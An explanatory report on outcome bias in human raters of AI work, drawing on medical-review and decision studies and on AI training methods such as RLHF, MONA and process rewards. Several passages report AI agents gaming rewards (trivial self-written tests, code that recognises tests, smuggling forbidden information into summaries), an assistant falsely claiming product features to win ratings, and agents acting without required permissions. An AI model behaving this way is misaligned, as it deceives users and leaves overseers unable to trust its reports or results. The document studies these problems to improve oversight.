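# Does domain expertise protect human raters from outcome bias in AI oversight?

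## What outcome bias is and where raters of AI work meet it

Raters, the people who score or compare AI outputs or actions for training, evaluation or monitoring, often know how the AI's work turned out, and that knowledge can change their ratings. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to move the customer databases of two shops to new servers. For each shop, the agent makes a backup, checks the health of the new disks, copies the tables at night, compares the row counts and switches the shop over. The first move succeeds. At the second shop, a disk fails an hour after the switch, and the shop stays offline until noon. A rater reads the log of the first move and gives the agent's steps six points out of seven. A week later, the same rater reads the second log and gives the same steps three points.

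When real runs of the same agent end differently, their steps usually differ too, because models choose their output partly at random. A rater comparing two real logs therefore has to separate bad luck from worse work. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes ten runs of each of six coding-agent set-ups on the same software tasks. The success rate differed by up to 24.9 percentage points depending on whether a task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded or only if every attempt did.

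Outcome bias means rating the quality of a decision higher or lower because of how it turned out, beyond what the result reveals about the decision. A failure sometimes does reveal something, such as a check that the agent skipped, and lowering the rating for that reason isn't outcome bias. To measure the bias, researchers show people the same process with a good result and with a bad one, then subtract one mean rating from the other. This difference, called the outcome gap, is three points in the database example.

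Hindsight bias is a different error, in which people who know that an event happened judge it more foreseeable than they would have beforehand. A rater who writes that the disk failure "was bound to happen" shows hindsight bias, while one who agrees that nobody could have seen it coming but still gives three points shows only outcome bias.

### The heart operation experiments

Outcome bias is hard to prove because a bad result may be a sign that the decision maker overlooked a danger. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) avoided this problem by giving participants all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the odds. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates read 15 short medical cases and rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). Baron and Hershey reminded them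 to judge "the quality of thinking that went into" each decision.

In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition and has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap between success and failure was 0.70. Students rated the successful version higher in only 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the gap.

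Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed a significant gap. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, yet their gaps ranged from 0.29 to 1.43.

Four further experiments ruled out other explanations. One replaced medical decisions with choices between sums of money, settled by a fair roulette wheel, so participants had little reason to suspect hidden facts. The gap was 9.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30, about twice what medical decisions had produced on the same scale. In another, participants predicted the physician's future competence, knowing that someone else performed the operation. The analysis included only people who said that the outcome should not count, yet they predicted competence 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale after a success.

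In the last experiment, the better decision came with the worse outcome. Students imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, where a red card won each of them $20. The classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card but little sense after a red one, so the classmate who lost had made the better decision. Yet of the 29 students who read about a loss, 12 became less willing to let the classmate decide again and three became more willing. Of the 29 who read about a win, one became less willing and 13 became more willing.

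Because the original samples were small, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran a preregistered replication of the heart case with 692 online participants, each of whom read a single version. The effect was large, with a Cohen's *d* (the gap divided by the standard deviation of the ratings) of 1.10 when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. Showing each participant only one version may explain part of the increase over 1988, as may the choice of one scenario that happens to work well.

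The replication differs from the original on whether people think the outcome should count. Its participants gave average answers above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said that the outcome should not count, and even they rated the decision differently depending on the outcome (*d* = 0.64, though with so few people the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1). The students in the 1988 original had seen the same decision with both outcomes, which probably made it easier to notice that the outcome was irrelevant. Raters of AI work are mostly in the same position as the replication's online participants. They see one run with one outcome, and many may think it is correct to take that outcome into account.

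Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, presented the heart case to 2,058 people in the United States and repeated it about a month later. In their questionnaire, the successful operation carried an 8% risk of death and the fatal one 2%. Participants gave the lower rating to the physician whose patient died, even though that operation was less risky.

| Heart operation, ratings from −3 to 3 | Mean after success | Mean after failure | Outcome gap |
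|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician decides | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient decides | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first round | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Toubia and colleagues, second round | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.60 |

None of these studies had a group that gave outcome-blind ratings, made without learning how the operation ended. We therefore cannot tell from the gap whether success raises a decision's rating, failure lowers it, or both.

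### How hindsight bias feeds outcome bias

The classic evidence for hindsight bias comes from a 1975 article, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Those who had learned of an ending gave it a higher probability than those who had not, in all 24 comparisons and by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, the difference was still 9.2 points when students were told to answer as if they did not know what had happened. Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success with 890 participants (*d* = 0.60) and two failures. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (2025, *Hindsight Bias*) found an effect of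 only *d* = 0.12 among 431 Brazilians.

Baron and Hershey connected the two biases by describing two ways an outcome can affect a rating. It can change the rating directly, or it can raise the judged probability of what happened, which then changes the rating. If the disk failure now looks likely, for example, an agent that ignored it looks careless. Baron and Hershey's experiments fixed the probabilities to isolate the direct effect, but outside the laboratory both effects can occur at once.

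In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń examined how outcomes affect moral judgments by changing how probable the harm seems. In their first experiment, 169 people read about a farmer who spends the flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills three people. Readers of the second version thought the farmer had less reason to rule out a flood, judged her more negligent and blamed her more. Once the analysis took perceived probability and negligence into account, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame. But those two judgments did not account for about two thirds of its effect on punishment. How much of an outcome's effect comes from hindsight therefore depends partly on what the rater is asked to judge.

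### Where ratings of AI work come from

Human ratings are used to train AI systems as well as to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, raters score or compare a model's outputs. A second model learns to predict the raters' preferences, and the first is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If raters mark down careful work because bad luck led to a poor outcome, they can train the model to be less careful.

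The method also assumes that raters can judge what they see. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that this is difficult when model outputs exceed human understanding. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress with these methods in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using them in production.

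A result rating scores the end product, such as whether the code passes its tests or the answer is right. A process rating scores how a decision was reached, given what was known at the time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites evidence from mathematics that supervising the intermediate steps can work better than supervising the outcome alone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) adds that this approach works best where each step has an answer that can be checked immediately. Open-ended agent work often lacks such answers, so a person has to judge the step, often while able to see the result.

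A rater can learn the result at several points:

- Code often arrives with its test results. A row of failed tests colours the reading of a design that may have been sensible.
- A chain of reasoning usually ends in a final answer. A rater who knows the answer to be wrong will look for the faulty step, and may settle on a sound one.
- A finished agent run shows the whole trajectory, the sequence of steps from the first to the final result. A rater who scrolls to the end before scoring the middle already knows which steps led to trouble.
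- An incident review starts from the harm. Baron and Hershey remark that nobody usually sets up a commission of inquiry into decisions that turned out well, so reviewers mostly see bad endings.
- A medical case on file normally includes the diagnosis that the doctors eventually reached.

The medical example shows why an evaluator might reveal the result on purpose. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 patient cases to AI systems, releasing the evidence in stages. Clinicians then rated a sample of the decisions for clinical validity and potential harm. They were given the final diagnosis because it exposes risks that people missed during care, but they had to judge each decision on the evidence available at that stage. The team names hindsight bias as a danger of this design. Rating only the final diagnosis would have missed potentially harmful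 decisions, since 55.2% of the hospital cases in which the AI system reached an acceptable final diagnosis included an earlier decision with moderate or severe potential for harm.

Users who rate a system after working with it have seen the result themselves. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) found in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* that users with better outcomes rated the same AI agent higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, even though the users' own behaviour had caused the difference in outcomes.

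### What "expertise" can mean

The obvious remedy is to hire domain experts, who have professional training and practice in the field of the work, instead of generalists, who have no such training. But an expert can have knowledge of the field without having practice at the exact task or training in evaluating others. A cardiologist who rates an AI system's advice on bypass surgery knows the field, but many cardiologists do not decide every week which patients should have the operation. The cardiologist may also lack training in evaluating others, which means having learned to score a colleague's decision against a standard, ideally with feedback on the scores.

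Knowledge of the field, practice at the task and training in evaluation probably affect outcome bias in different ways. Knowledge of the field gives a rater an independent estimate of the odds, which should weaken the part of the bias that works through hindsight. Of the remedies Kneer and Skoczeń tried, having an expert state the probability of harm worked best. Yet Baron and Hershey's participants were given the exact odds and still rated decisions differently depending on the outcome. Practice at the task may supply memories of sound decisions that ended badly, but it may also make it easier to explain why a failure had to happen. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, conclude from earlier research that a more coherent explanation strengthens hindsight bias. Training in evaluation bears on the outcome's direct effect on the score, because it can teach the rater what the score is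 supposed to measure.

Some AI work also spans more than one field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) is about tasks beyond the competence of any single expert. A cardiologist rating work on such a task would be a generalist for part of it.

The heart operation studies recruited students and members of the public, so they don't show whether expertise reduces outcome bias. We need to know whether domain experts who have seen the result show a smaller outcome gap than generalists who rate the same process and, if so, which kind of expertise accounts for the difference. Evidence that experts are more accurate overall is not enough, since an expert may catch errors that a generalist misses and still take just as many points off a sound decision because it ended badly.

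## Deciding whether a rater should use the outcome at all

A failure can be a sign of bad work, so part of the drop in a rating after a failure may be justified. The justified part is larger when unsound work fails much more often than sound work, and when the rater knows little about the work beforehand.

### How far a failure should move a rating

Suppose a sound process succeeds 80% of the time and an unsound one 60%. A rater who has only skimmed an agent's log sees a 50% chance that the process was sound, and then learns that the run failed. In 100 runs split evenly between sound and unsound processes, 10 sound runs and 20 unsound ones would fail. Since 10 of the 30 failures come from sound processes, the rater should now see about a 33% chance that this process was sound.

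Another rater has inspected every step and is 95% sure the work is sound. Among 100 runs like that, 19 of the 95 sound ones and 2 of the 5 unsound ones would fail. Since 19 of the 21 failures come from sound work, seeing a failure should lower this rater's confidence only to about 90%.

Both calculations use Bayes' rule. After a failure, the rule multiplies the odds that the process was sound by the ratio of the two failure rates, 20% for a sound process and 40% for an unsound one. This halves the odds, from 1:1 to 1:2 for the rater who skimmed and from 19:1 to 9.5:1 for the one who inspected. A success raises the odds by a third. To convert the odds into scores, suppose a sound process deserves six points and an unsound one two, and each rater gives the average of the two, weighted by their confidence that the process was sound.

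| Confidence before the result | After a success | After a failure | Justified outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (skimmed the log) | 57% | 33% | 0.95 points |
| 95% (inspected every step) | 96% | 90% | 0.23 points |

If both raters show an outcome gap of one point, the one who skimmed has almost no outcome bias, while more than three quarters of the other's gap is bias. The better a rater can judge the process directly, the less the result should move the rating. Domain experts can usually judge the process better than generalists, so the result should move their ratings less, and an expert who shows the same gap as a generalist is more biased.

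But the expert's confidence has to match their accuracy. If experts who feel 95% sure are right only 75% of the time, a failure should lower their confidence to 60%.

Baron and Hershey used the term "actor information" for facts that only the decision maker has. A result can hint at such facts. They thought it could be appropriate to judge by results when the rater has little other information, especially if decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. Their own cases contained no such facts, so a different outcome did not justify a different rating. Raters of AI work rarely have all the facts the agent had, because a log may omit something the agent read or misdescribe something it did.

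Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, objected that research on judging decisions by their outcomes had failed to establish that the habit was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers can study the habit without settling that question. Someone who runs a rating pipeline does have to settle it, because the justified part of the outcome's effect on ratings is useful and the rest is error.

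How well a result indicates the quality of the reasoning also depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' answers with their reasoning in mathematics and in judging which of two responses people prefer. In mathematics, models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible wrong answers. In the preference task, they often picked the right response but justified it badly.

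Even in mathematics, a right answer can rest on faulty reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 32 questions on which all of a small model's right answers had rested on faulty reasoning. On the same questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 also rested on faulty reasoning.

### How biased ratings reward shortcuts

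Outcome bias does more damage in training than in a single review, because training acts on average ratings. Take raters who have inspected the process fully, so that their whole outcome gap is bias. Let *q* be the rating the process deserves, *p* its success rate and *b* the gap. If raters add half the gap after a success and subtract half after a failure, then

mean rating = *p*(*q* + *b*/2) + (1 − *p*)(*q* − *b*/2) = *q* + *b*(*p* − 1/2).

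A worse process therefore outranks a better one whenever the difference in quality is smaller than *b* times the difference in success rates.

Suppose there are two versions of the database agent. The careful version compares the row counts before switching a shop over and stops if they disagree, which leaves 30% of its moves unfinished. The other skips this check and finishes 95%, but some of the finished moves have lost customer records, and nobody notices for weeks. Because the check is one step among many, raters who didn't know the results would score the two versions almost the same, with 6.0 points for the careful one and 5.8 for the other.

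Now let *b* be 1, which is close to the 0.90 in the original heart case and to the one-point gap among supervising doctors in the next section. The careful version scores 6.0 + 0.20 = 6.20 and the shortcut scores 5.8 + 0.45 = 6.25, so training favours the shortcut. With these success rates, the bias reverses any quality difference smaller than 0.25 points.

An agent that finishes more moves does deserve a higher rating, but *q* already includes whatever a well-informed rater could foresee about the chance of success. The outcome gap counts that success a second time, and includes only the part that shows up before the rating.

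Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions, and these all favour the process that succeeds more often. Suppose single ratings scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of one point. The shortcut then gets the higher average rating about 64% of the time with 100 ratings of each version, and more than 99.9% of the time with 10,000 of each.

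People make this mistake with real money at stake. *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) reports an experiment in which an agent chose between two lotteries on behalf of a principal. One lottery was clearly better overall but paid less than the other in most cases. A die shows how this can happen. Say the worse lottery pays $1 to $6, matching the number rolled, and the better one pays $6.10 on a one and 90 cents less than the worse one on any other roll. The better lottery offers the same six prizes plus ten cents each, but it pays less on five rolls out of six.

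The principals saw the agent's choice and both payoffs, then decided whether to give a bonus. Loewenfeld found that principals preferred the better lottery themselves but were more likely to reward agents for choosing the worse one. Agents expected this, but most still chose the better lottery. More strategic agents were more likely to choose the worse lottery when they expected it to earn the bonus. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, would probably lead an AI agent to do the same.

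Using raters with no stake in the result does not remove outcome bias either. *Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) reports an experiment in which luck changed how principals judged an agent's effort, even though they could observe the effort perfectly. Having independent third parties make the judgment did not solve the problem. Agents who controlled what the principals learned about luck used the bias to reduce their own punishments.

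Tests show that AI agents can succeed while breaking procedural rules often enough to change a ranking. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) ran 14 models on 47 simulated cases, built from real ones, in which an agent helps a patient obtain care. A program checked the final outcomes and whether the agent had permission and evidence for each action. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission.

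Kimi K3 reached the outcomes in 61.7% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 53.9%, but Terra did so without breaking a rule in 46.1% of runs, against 36.9% for Kimi. If a fully compliant success deserves one point and any other run none, raters would need an outcome gap (the extra score they give a run for reaching the outcome) of about 1.2 points to put Kimi first. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 tied on compliant successes at 52.5%, but Opus reached the outcomes more often, so any outcome gap would put it ahead. The confidence intervals are typically 22 percentage points wide, so the true order of such close pairs is uncertain.

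*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found a similar pattern on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained violations, such as telling a customer about a policy that didn't exist, and rejecting those successes changed the ranking of the models. The percentages are rough because a language model did the judging and a manual analysis of 131 cases found contradictory scoring in the benchmark.

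### The case for rating plans in foresight

If knowing the outcome biases ratings, one remedy is to rate each step by whether it looks like a good idea before anyone knows how it turned out. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Stuhlmüller and Byun on the approach of the research organisation Ought, gives two main reasons for doing this. First, many important tasks have no usable outcome. For example, a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects would take too many decades to score. Second, a capable system that learns from outcomes will eventually find ways to raise its score without doing better work.

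The essay gives the example of an AI system that advises a business. Training on results would reward advice that led to high returns, while training on process would reward advice that a supervisor judged good in advance, after examining it thoroughly with AI tools. Stuhlmüller and Byun, who favor training on process, concede that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results replaced more structured ones and performed much better.

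*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the reward for each action plus all expected later rewards. The agent can therefore learn to take early steps that increase its reward at the end, even if no person would have approved of them. MONA trains the agent to maximise only the reward for the current action. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, that reward includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may research that estimate at length but must not base it on what the action actually led to.

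In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote correct but trivial tests, and its code passed them but did badly on separate high-quality tests. A model trained with MONA on the same rewards scored lower on its own tests but higher on the separate ones.

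In another experiment, an agent summarised an application and then decided on it using only the summary. It was supposed to ignore one piece of information, but using that information raised the reward. MONA prevented the agent from smuggling the information into the summary as long as approval reflected how good the summary looked. The smuggling returned when Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on results, by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision. An outcome-biased rater could undo MONA in a similar way, since the rater's approval would depend partly on the result.

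The paper ranks ways of forming approval by how much they depend on results. The most cautious overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this will often be the right choice. At the other extreme, the overseer lets the agent finish the run and scores the outcome, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

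A rater judging by foresight can still use some of what happens during a run. In the comments on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post about MONA, Shah recommended showing the overseer the immediate consequence of each action when an agent operates a computer. A rater who sees which page a click opened will make fewer silly mistakes, and the agent also saw that page before its next step.

An agent trained with MONA can still cheat within a single step, for instance by writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. It also can't learn a good strategy that people fail to recognise in advance, such as move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which looked like a blunder to top players. The paper advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating by other means.

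### The case for results

Results are easy to check and hard to dispute. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, explains that rewarding correct answers became a mainstream way to train reasoning in mathematics and code because an automatic check takes few resources and avoids the subjectivity of judging steps.

Results can also expose failures that no rater foresaw. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) point out that a rater's forecast may depend on what the AI system has just told them. A shopping assistant can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has a feature, and the customer finds out only after buying it. Their method shows the evaluator a simulated result before asking for feedback.

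The researchers trained one assistant on immediate feedback and another on this simulated hindsight, then tested both on 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the first assistant and 3.69 for the second. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the first assistant's ratings fell to 2.65, while the second's were 3.71. Regret rates were 64% for the first and 23% for the second. Average utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second, on a scale that gave −1 for a product that failed the requirements, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

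This is strong evidence that results help when the rater can't check what the AI system says. The shoppers couldn't see the product details, so a disappointing purchase revealed a false claim. A domain expert with the specifications could have caught the claim without waiting for the result. The experiment also didn't test human outcome bias in training, because a language model was the evaluator and people only tried the finished assistants. Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight for future superhuman systems, since feedback based on results can reward a harmful multi-step plan.

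Many results are much more informative than one. A single failure lowered the confidence of the rater who had inspected every step from 95% to 90%. If 20 independent runs of the same process produce only 12 successes, that rater's confidence should fall from 95% to 70%. An evaluator can count the successes automatically, without asking anyone to change their rating of any individual run.

### How process and outcome rewards compare now

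Recent research on training favors neither outcome rewards nor process rewards in general. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards scale well but don't show which step caused a failure, while process rewards give more detailed feedback but cost more to collect and are easier to exploit if badly specified. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that the models that usually score the steps are themselves trained and can be biased.

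The lack of detail in outcome rewards may matter less than people used to think. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. But the theorem is about how much data learning needs, so it doesn't help when the outcome measure leaves out harms such as lost customer records.

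Rewarding the process has clear benefits where a model can reach right answers through bad reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics with a reward that scored the whole solution against a rubric for each problem. They gave it 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 competition and counted the problems it solved at least once with both a right answer and valid reasoning. It solved 62.6% of the problems this way, compared with 26.7% after training on answers alone. Jumps to a correct answer without a derivation fell by 71%.

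Process scores can mislead too. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that bonuses for good-looking steps can favour fluent but incorrect reasoning. Its method keeps the correctness of the answer dominant and uses step scores to compare wrong attempts. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that process rewards lead to the best final results only if the actions with the highest total process reward are also best for the outcome. If raters systematically prefer worse steps, training will reinforce those steps.

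Raters can also give too much weight to minor rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined agent runs with perfect outcome scores and found that a Claude model broke a rule in 128 of 140 runs by writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. In 11 instances, agents did arithmetic without the required calculator, which is more likely to result in a wrong bill. Telling a harmless breach from a dangerous one takes knowledge of the field, so an expert's process rating is worth paying for here.

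*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained only to judge final answers generally became better at finding faulty steps. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became more accurate on answers but later got worse at finding faulty steps. Judging results well therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge, at least an automated one, can assess the process.

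### When to show the result

A rater should see the result only if it could reveal something about the process that the record doesn't. The record should contain what the agent knew at each step, including error messages and other immediate responses. If the record is enough to judge the work, the rater should submit a process rating before learning how the run ended. A later section compares ways to arrange this.

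If the record may be incomplete or false, the rater should give a score before seeing the outcome. After seeing it, the rater may change the score only by naming a fact about the process that the result helped to uncover, such as a false claim or a skipped check. Both scores should be kept. If the rater can't judge the process even after seeing the result, the options are to use automatic results from many runs or to find a rater who can.

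When a program already scores the result, that score should be stored separately from the process rating. Otherwise, an outcome-biased rater adds the same success or failure to the training signal a second time.

In the database example, the rater would first score the agent's steps without knowing about the outage. After learning of it, the rater might go back to the log to look at the disk check. The score should fall if the agent misread a warning there, but stay at six if the disks passed and the agent had no reason to doubt them.

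## How doctors rate care when they know how the patient fared

Medicine is the closest existing test of whether experts can rate a decision fairly after seeing its result. Doctors regularly review each other's decisions from a written record, which usually includes what happened to the patient. The United Kingdom requires hospitals to evaluate care by having clinicians reread case notes, as Te (2022) explains in *Mortality case note review use for hospital care quality improvement*. Some of these reviews concern patients who died, so the reviewer knows the outcome before reading the notes. Hutchinson (2013) used 1,566 cases to examine a method for assessing the care of people who die in hospital, in which reviewers combine structured comments with scores.

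Doctors reviewing a case can judge much of the care directly, so if they rate matched versions of it differently depending on the outcome, most of that difference is probably bias.

### When the same mistake does more harm

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anesthesiologists to review 21 cases of patient harm from eight classes of anesthetic complication. They also wrote a second version of each case, identical except that a patient who had recovered was now left with permanent damage, or the reverse. The reviewers, who did not know the purpose of the study, used their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

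Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Every patient in this study suffered harm, so the reviewers always had a reason to look for mistakes, but the severity of the harm still changed their verdicts. A rater of AI agents would face the same situation when comparing a run that took a shop offline for a morning with one that permanently lost the shop's records.

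### Doctors who never learned the result

*The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (Gupta, Schriger and Tabas, 2011) included an outcome-blind group, which the heart operation studies lacked. In it, 587 emergency physicians rated the care in six scenarios, which ranged from poor to outstanding. Some physicians read the scenarios without endings, and the rest read them with a mixture of good and bad endings.

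In all six scenarios, doctors rated care highest after a good outcome and lowest after a bad one. Relative to ratings given without knowing the outcome, good outcomes raised ratings more than bad outcomes lowered them, accounting for more than half of the gap between the two.

For middling care, the gap was about one step on a five-step scale, for instance from "good" to "average". It was smaller when the care was plainly good or plainly bad. The gap was therefore largest for the kind of work where expert judgment is most needed.

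Plaum, Visser and colleagues repeated four of these scenarios with 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024). For each case, software assigned each doctor a good ending, a bad ending or no ending. The doctors rated the care, said whether it was adequate and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been.

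| Case, with the quality of care it was written to show | Called adequate: good outcome | No outcome | Bad outcome | Estimated chance of a bad outcome (good / none / bad ending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, excellent | no significant difference | | | 7% / 7% / 8% |
| Abdominal pain, good | 88% | 84% | 44% | 20% / 15% / 32% |
| Trauma, below average | 43% | 31% | 9% | 32% / 32% / 44% |
| Chest pain, poor | 24% | 8% | 5% | 38% / 49% / 62% |

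A bad outcome lowered approval most when the doctor had given good care, as in the abdominal pain case, where approval fell by 40 percentage points. Approval of the poor care in the chest pain case was already too low to fall much, but a good outcome tripled it, from 8% to 24%.

Together, these shifts can nearly erase a large difference in rated quality. When doctors didn't know the outcomes, the abdominal pain care scored 53 percentage points higher than the trauma care. When they knew that the abdominal pain patient did badly and the trauma patient did well, the scores were 44% and 43%. A training method that learned from those ratings would treat the two kinds of care as almost equally good.

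In the abdominal pain and trauma cases, bad outcomes changed doctors' opinions more than good outcomes did, the reverse of what Gupta and colleagues found. This may be partly because doctors could only answer yes or no. If 84% already approve, a good outcome can raise approval by at most 16 percentage points. The confidence intervals for "good outcome" and "no outcome" also overlap in all three cases, so the Dutch evidence that good outcomes raise ratings is weaker than the evidence that bad outcomes lower them.

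The estimates in the last column show hindsight bias. Doctors who read that the abdominal pain patient did badly estimated that the chance of this had been about twice as high as doctors who read no ending did. Some of the drop in their ratings may have come from that belief, but the study did not measure how much.

The headache case is the exception, because the outcome affected neither the doctors' ratings nor their estimates of the risk. Plaum and colleagues suggest that all the doctors recognised the bad outcome as rare, whichever ending they had read. But the care in this case was also excellent, and Gupta and colleagues had found little bias where quality was obvious, so we can't tell from this one case which explanation is right.

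A smaller British survey also had mixed results. Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) asked 93 clinicians to score the care in three cases for a fictional review meeting (discussed in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* on the St Emlyn's blog). In each case, the patient either recovered fully or died shortly after going home. Clinicians scored the care of a patient with a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died. For a patient with a headache, they scored it as adequate after a recovery and poor after a death. Scores for a patient with chest pain showed no such difference.

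In the Dutch study, the headache case showed no effect but the chest pain case did, so the patient's complaint does not predict whether the outcome will matter. St Emlyn's notes that each of the three British cases received every possible score, from very poor to excellent, and Te reports moderate to high disagreement between clinicians who review the same real case notes. An expert's rating can therefore be far from the average for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which makes the bias hard to spot in any single review.

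### Good reasons for a biased score

A manager might ask raters to explain their scores in order to catch outcome bias. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 doctors who supervised trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam and explained their scores as part of their job. On average, they had practised for 19.5 years and supervised for 7.9. Their programme had taught them how to give feedback, so they had at least some training in evaluating others.

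Each supervisor read six cases in which a trainee settled on one diagnosis without considering or testing for another plausible one. In one case, a trainee assumes that a breathless patient has pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering a blood clot in the lung. In one version the patient recovers, and in the other the patient turns out to have a clot and gets worse. Each supervisor saw three cases that ended well and three that ended badly.

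The trainees scored 6.26 out of 10 on average when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The pass mark in Dutch education is 6, so on average the same reasoning passed only when the patient recovered. Van Sassen and colleagues add that supervisors in practice mostly give scores between 4 and 9, which makes a one-point gap larger than it looks.

After scoring each trainee, the supervisors wrote down what had gone well and what could improve. The researchers split these comments into separate ideas and found that 97% concerned the process. Even after bad outcomes, supervisors hardly ever cited the outcome as a reason for criticism. They wrote about the questions the trainee should have asked and the tests they should have ordered. But they found more to criticise after a bad outcome, with 2.35 negative ideas per case compared with 1.80 after a good one. The amount of praise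 hardly changed.

The 97% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers counted any comment that did not mention the outcome as a comment on process. Two coders also agreed only moderately to substantially on a sample of the comments. But even if the true figure were much lower, someone reading the comments could not have told that the scores depended on the outcome. An audit that searches raters' explanations for mentions of the outcome would flag almost none of them.

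The supervisors then scored each trainee again without referring to their first score. Neither the average score nor the gap between scores for good and bad outcomes changed significantly. Writing out reasons had not led the supervisors to correct themselves. They still knew the outcome when they scored again, so the experiment did not test whether a rater could correct a score after forgetting the outcome or before learning it.

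The lower scores may have been justified. The trainee had overlooked a possible diagnosis in both versions, and the version with the bad outcome stated what it was. Supervisors who read about a blood clot may have noticed a real omission that supervisors who read about a recovery missed. If so, the score after the bad outcome was the more accurate one, and the other supervisors were too lenient. The study had no outcome-blind group, so it cannot show whether this happened.

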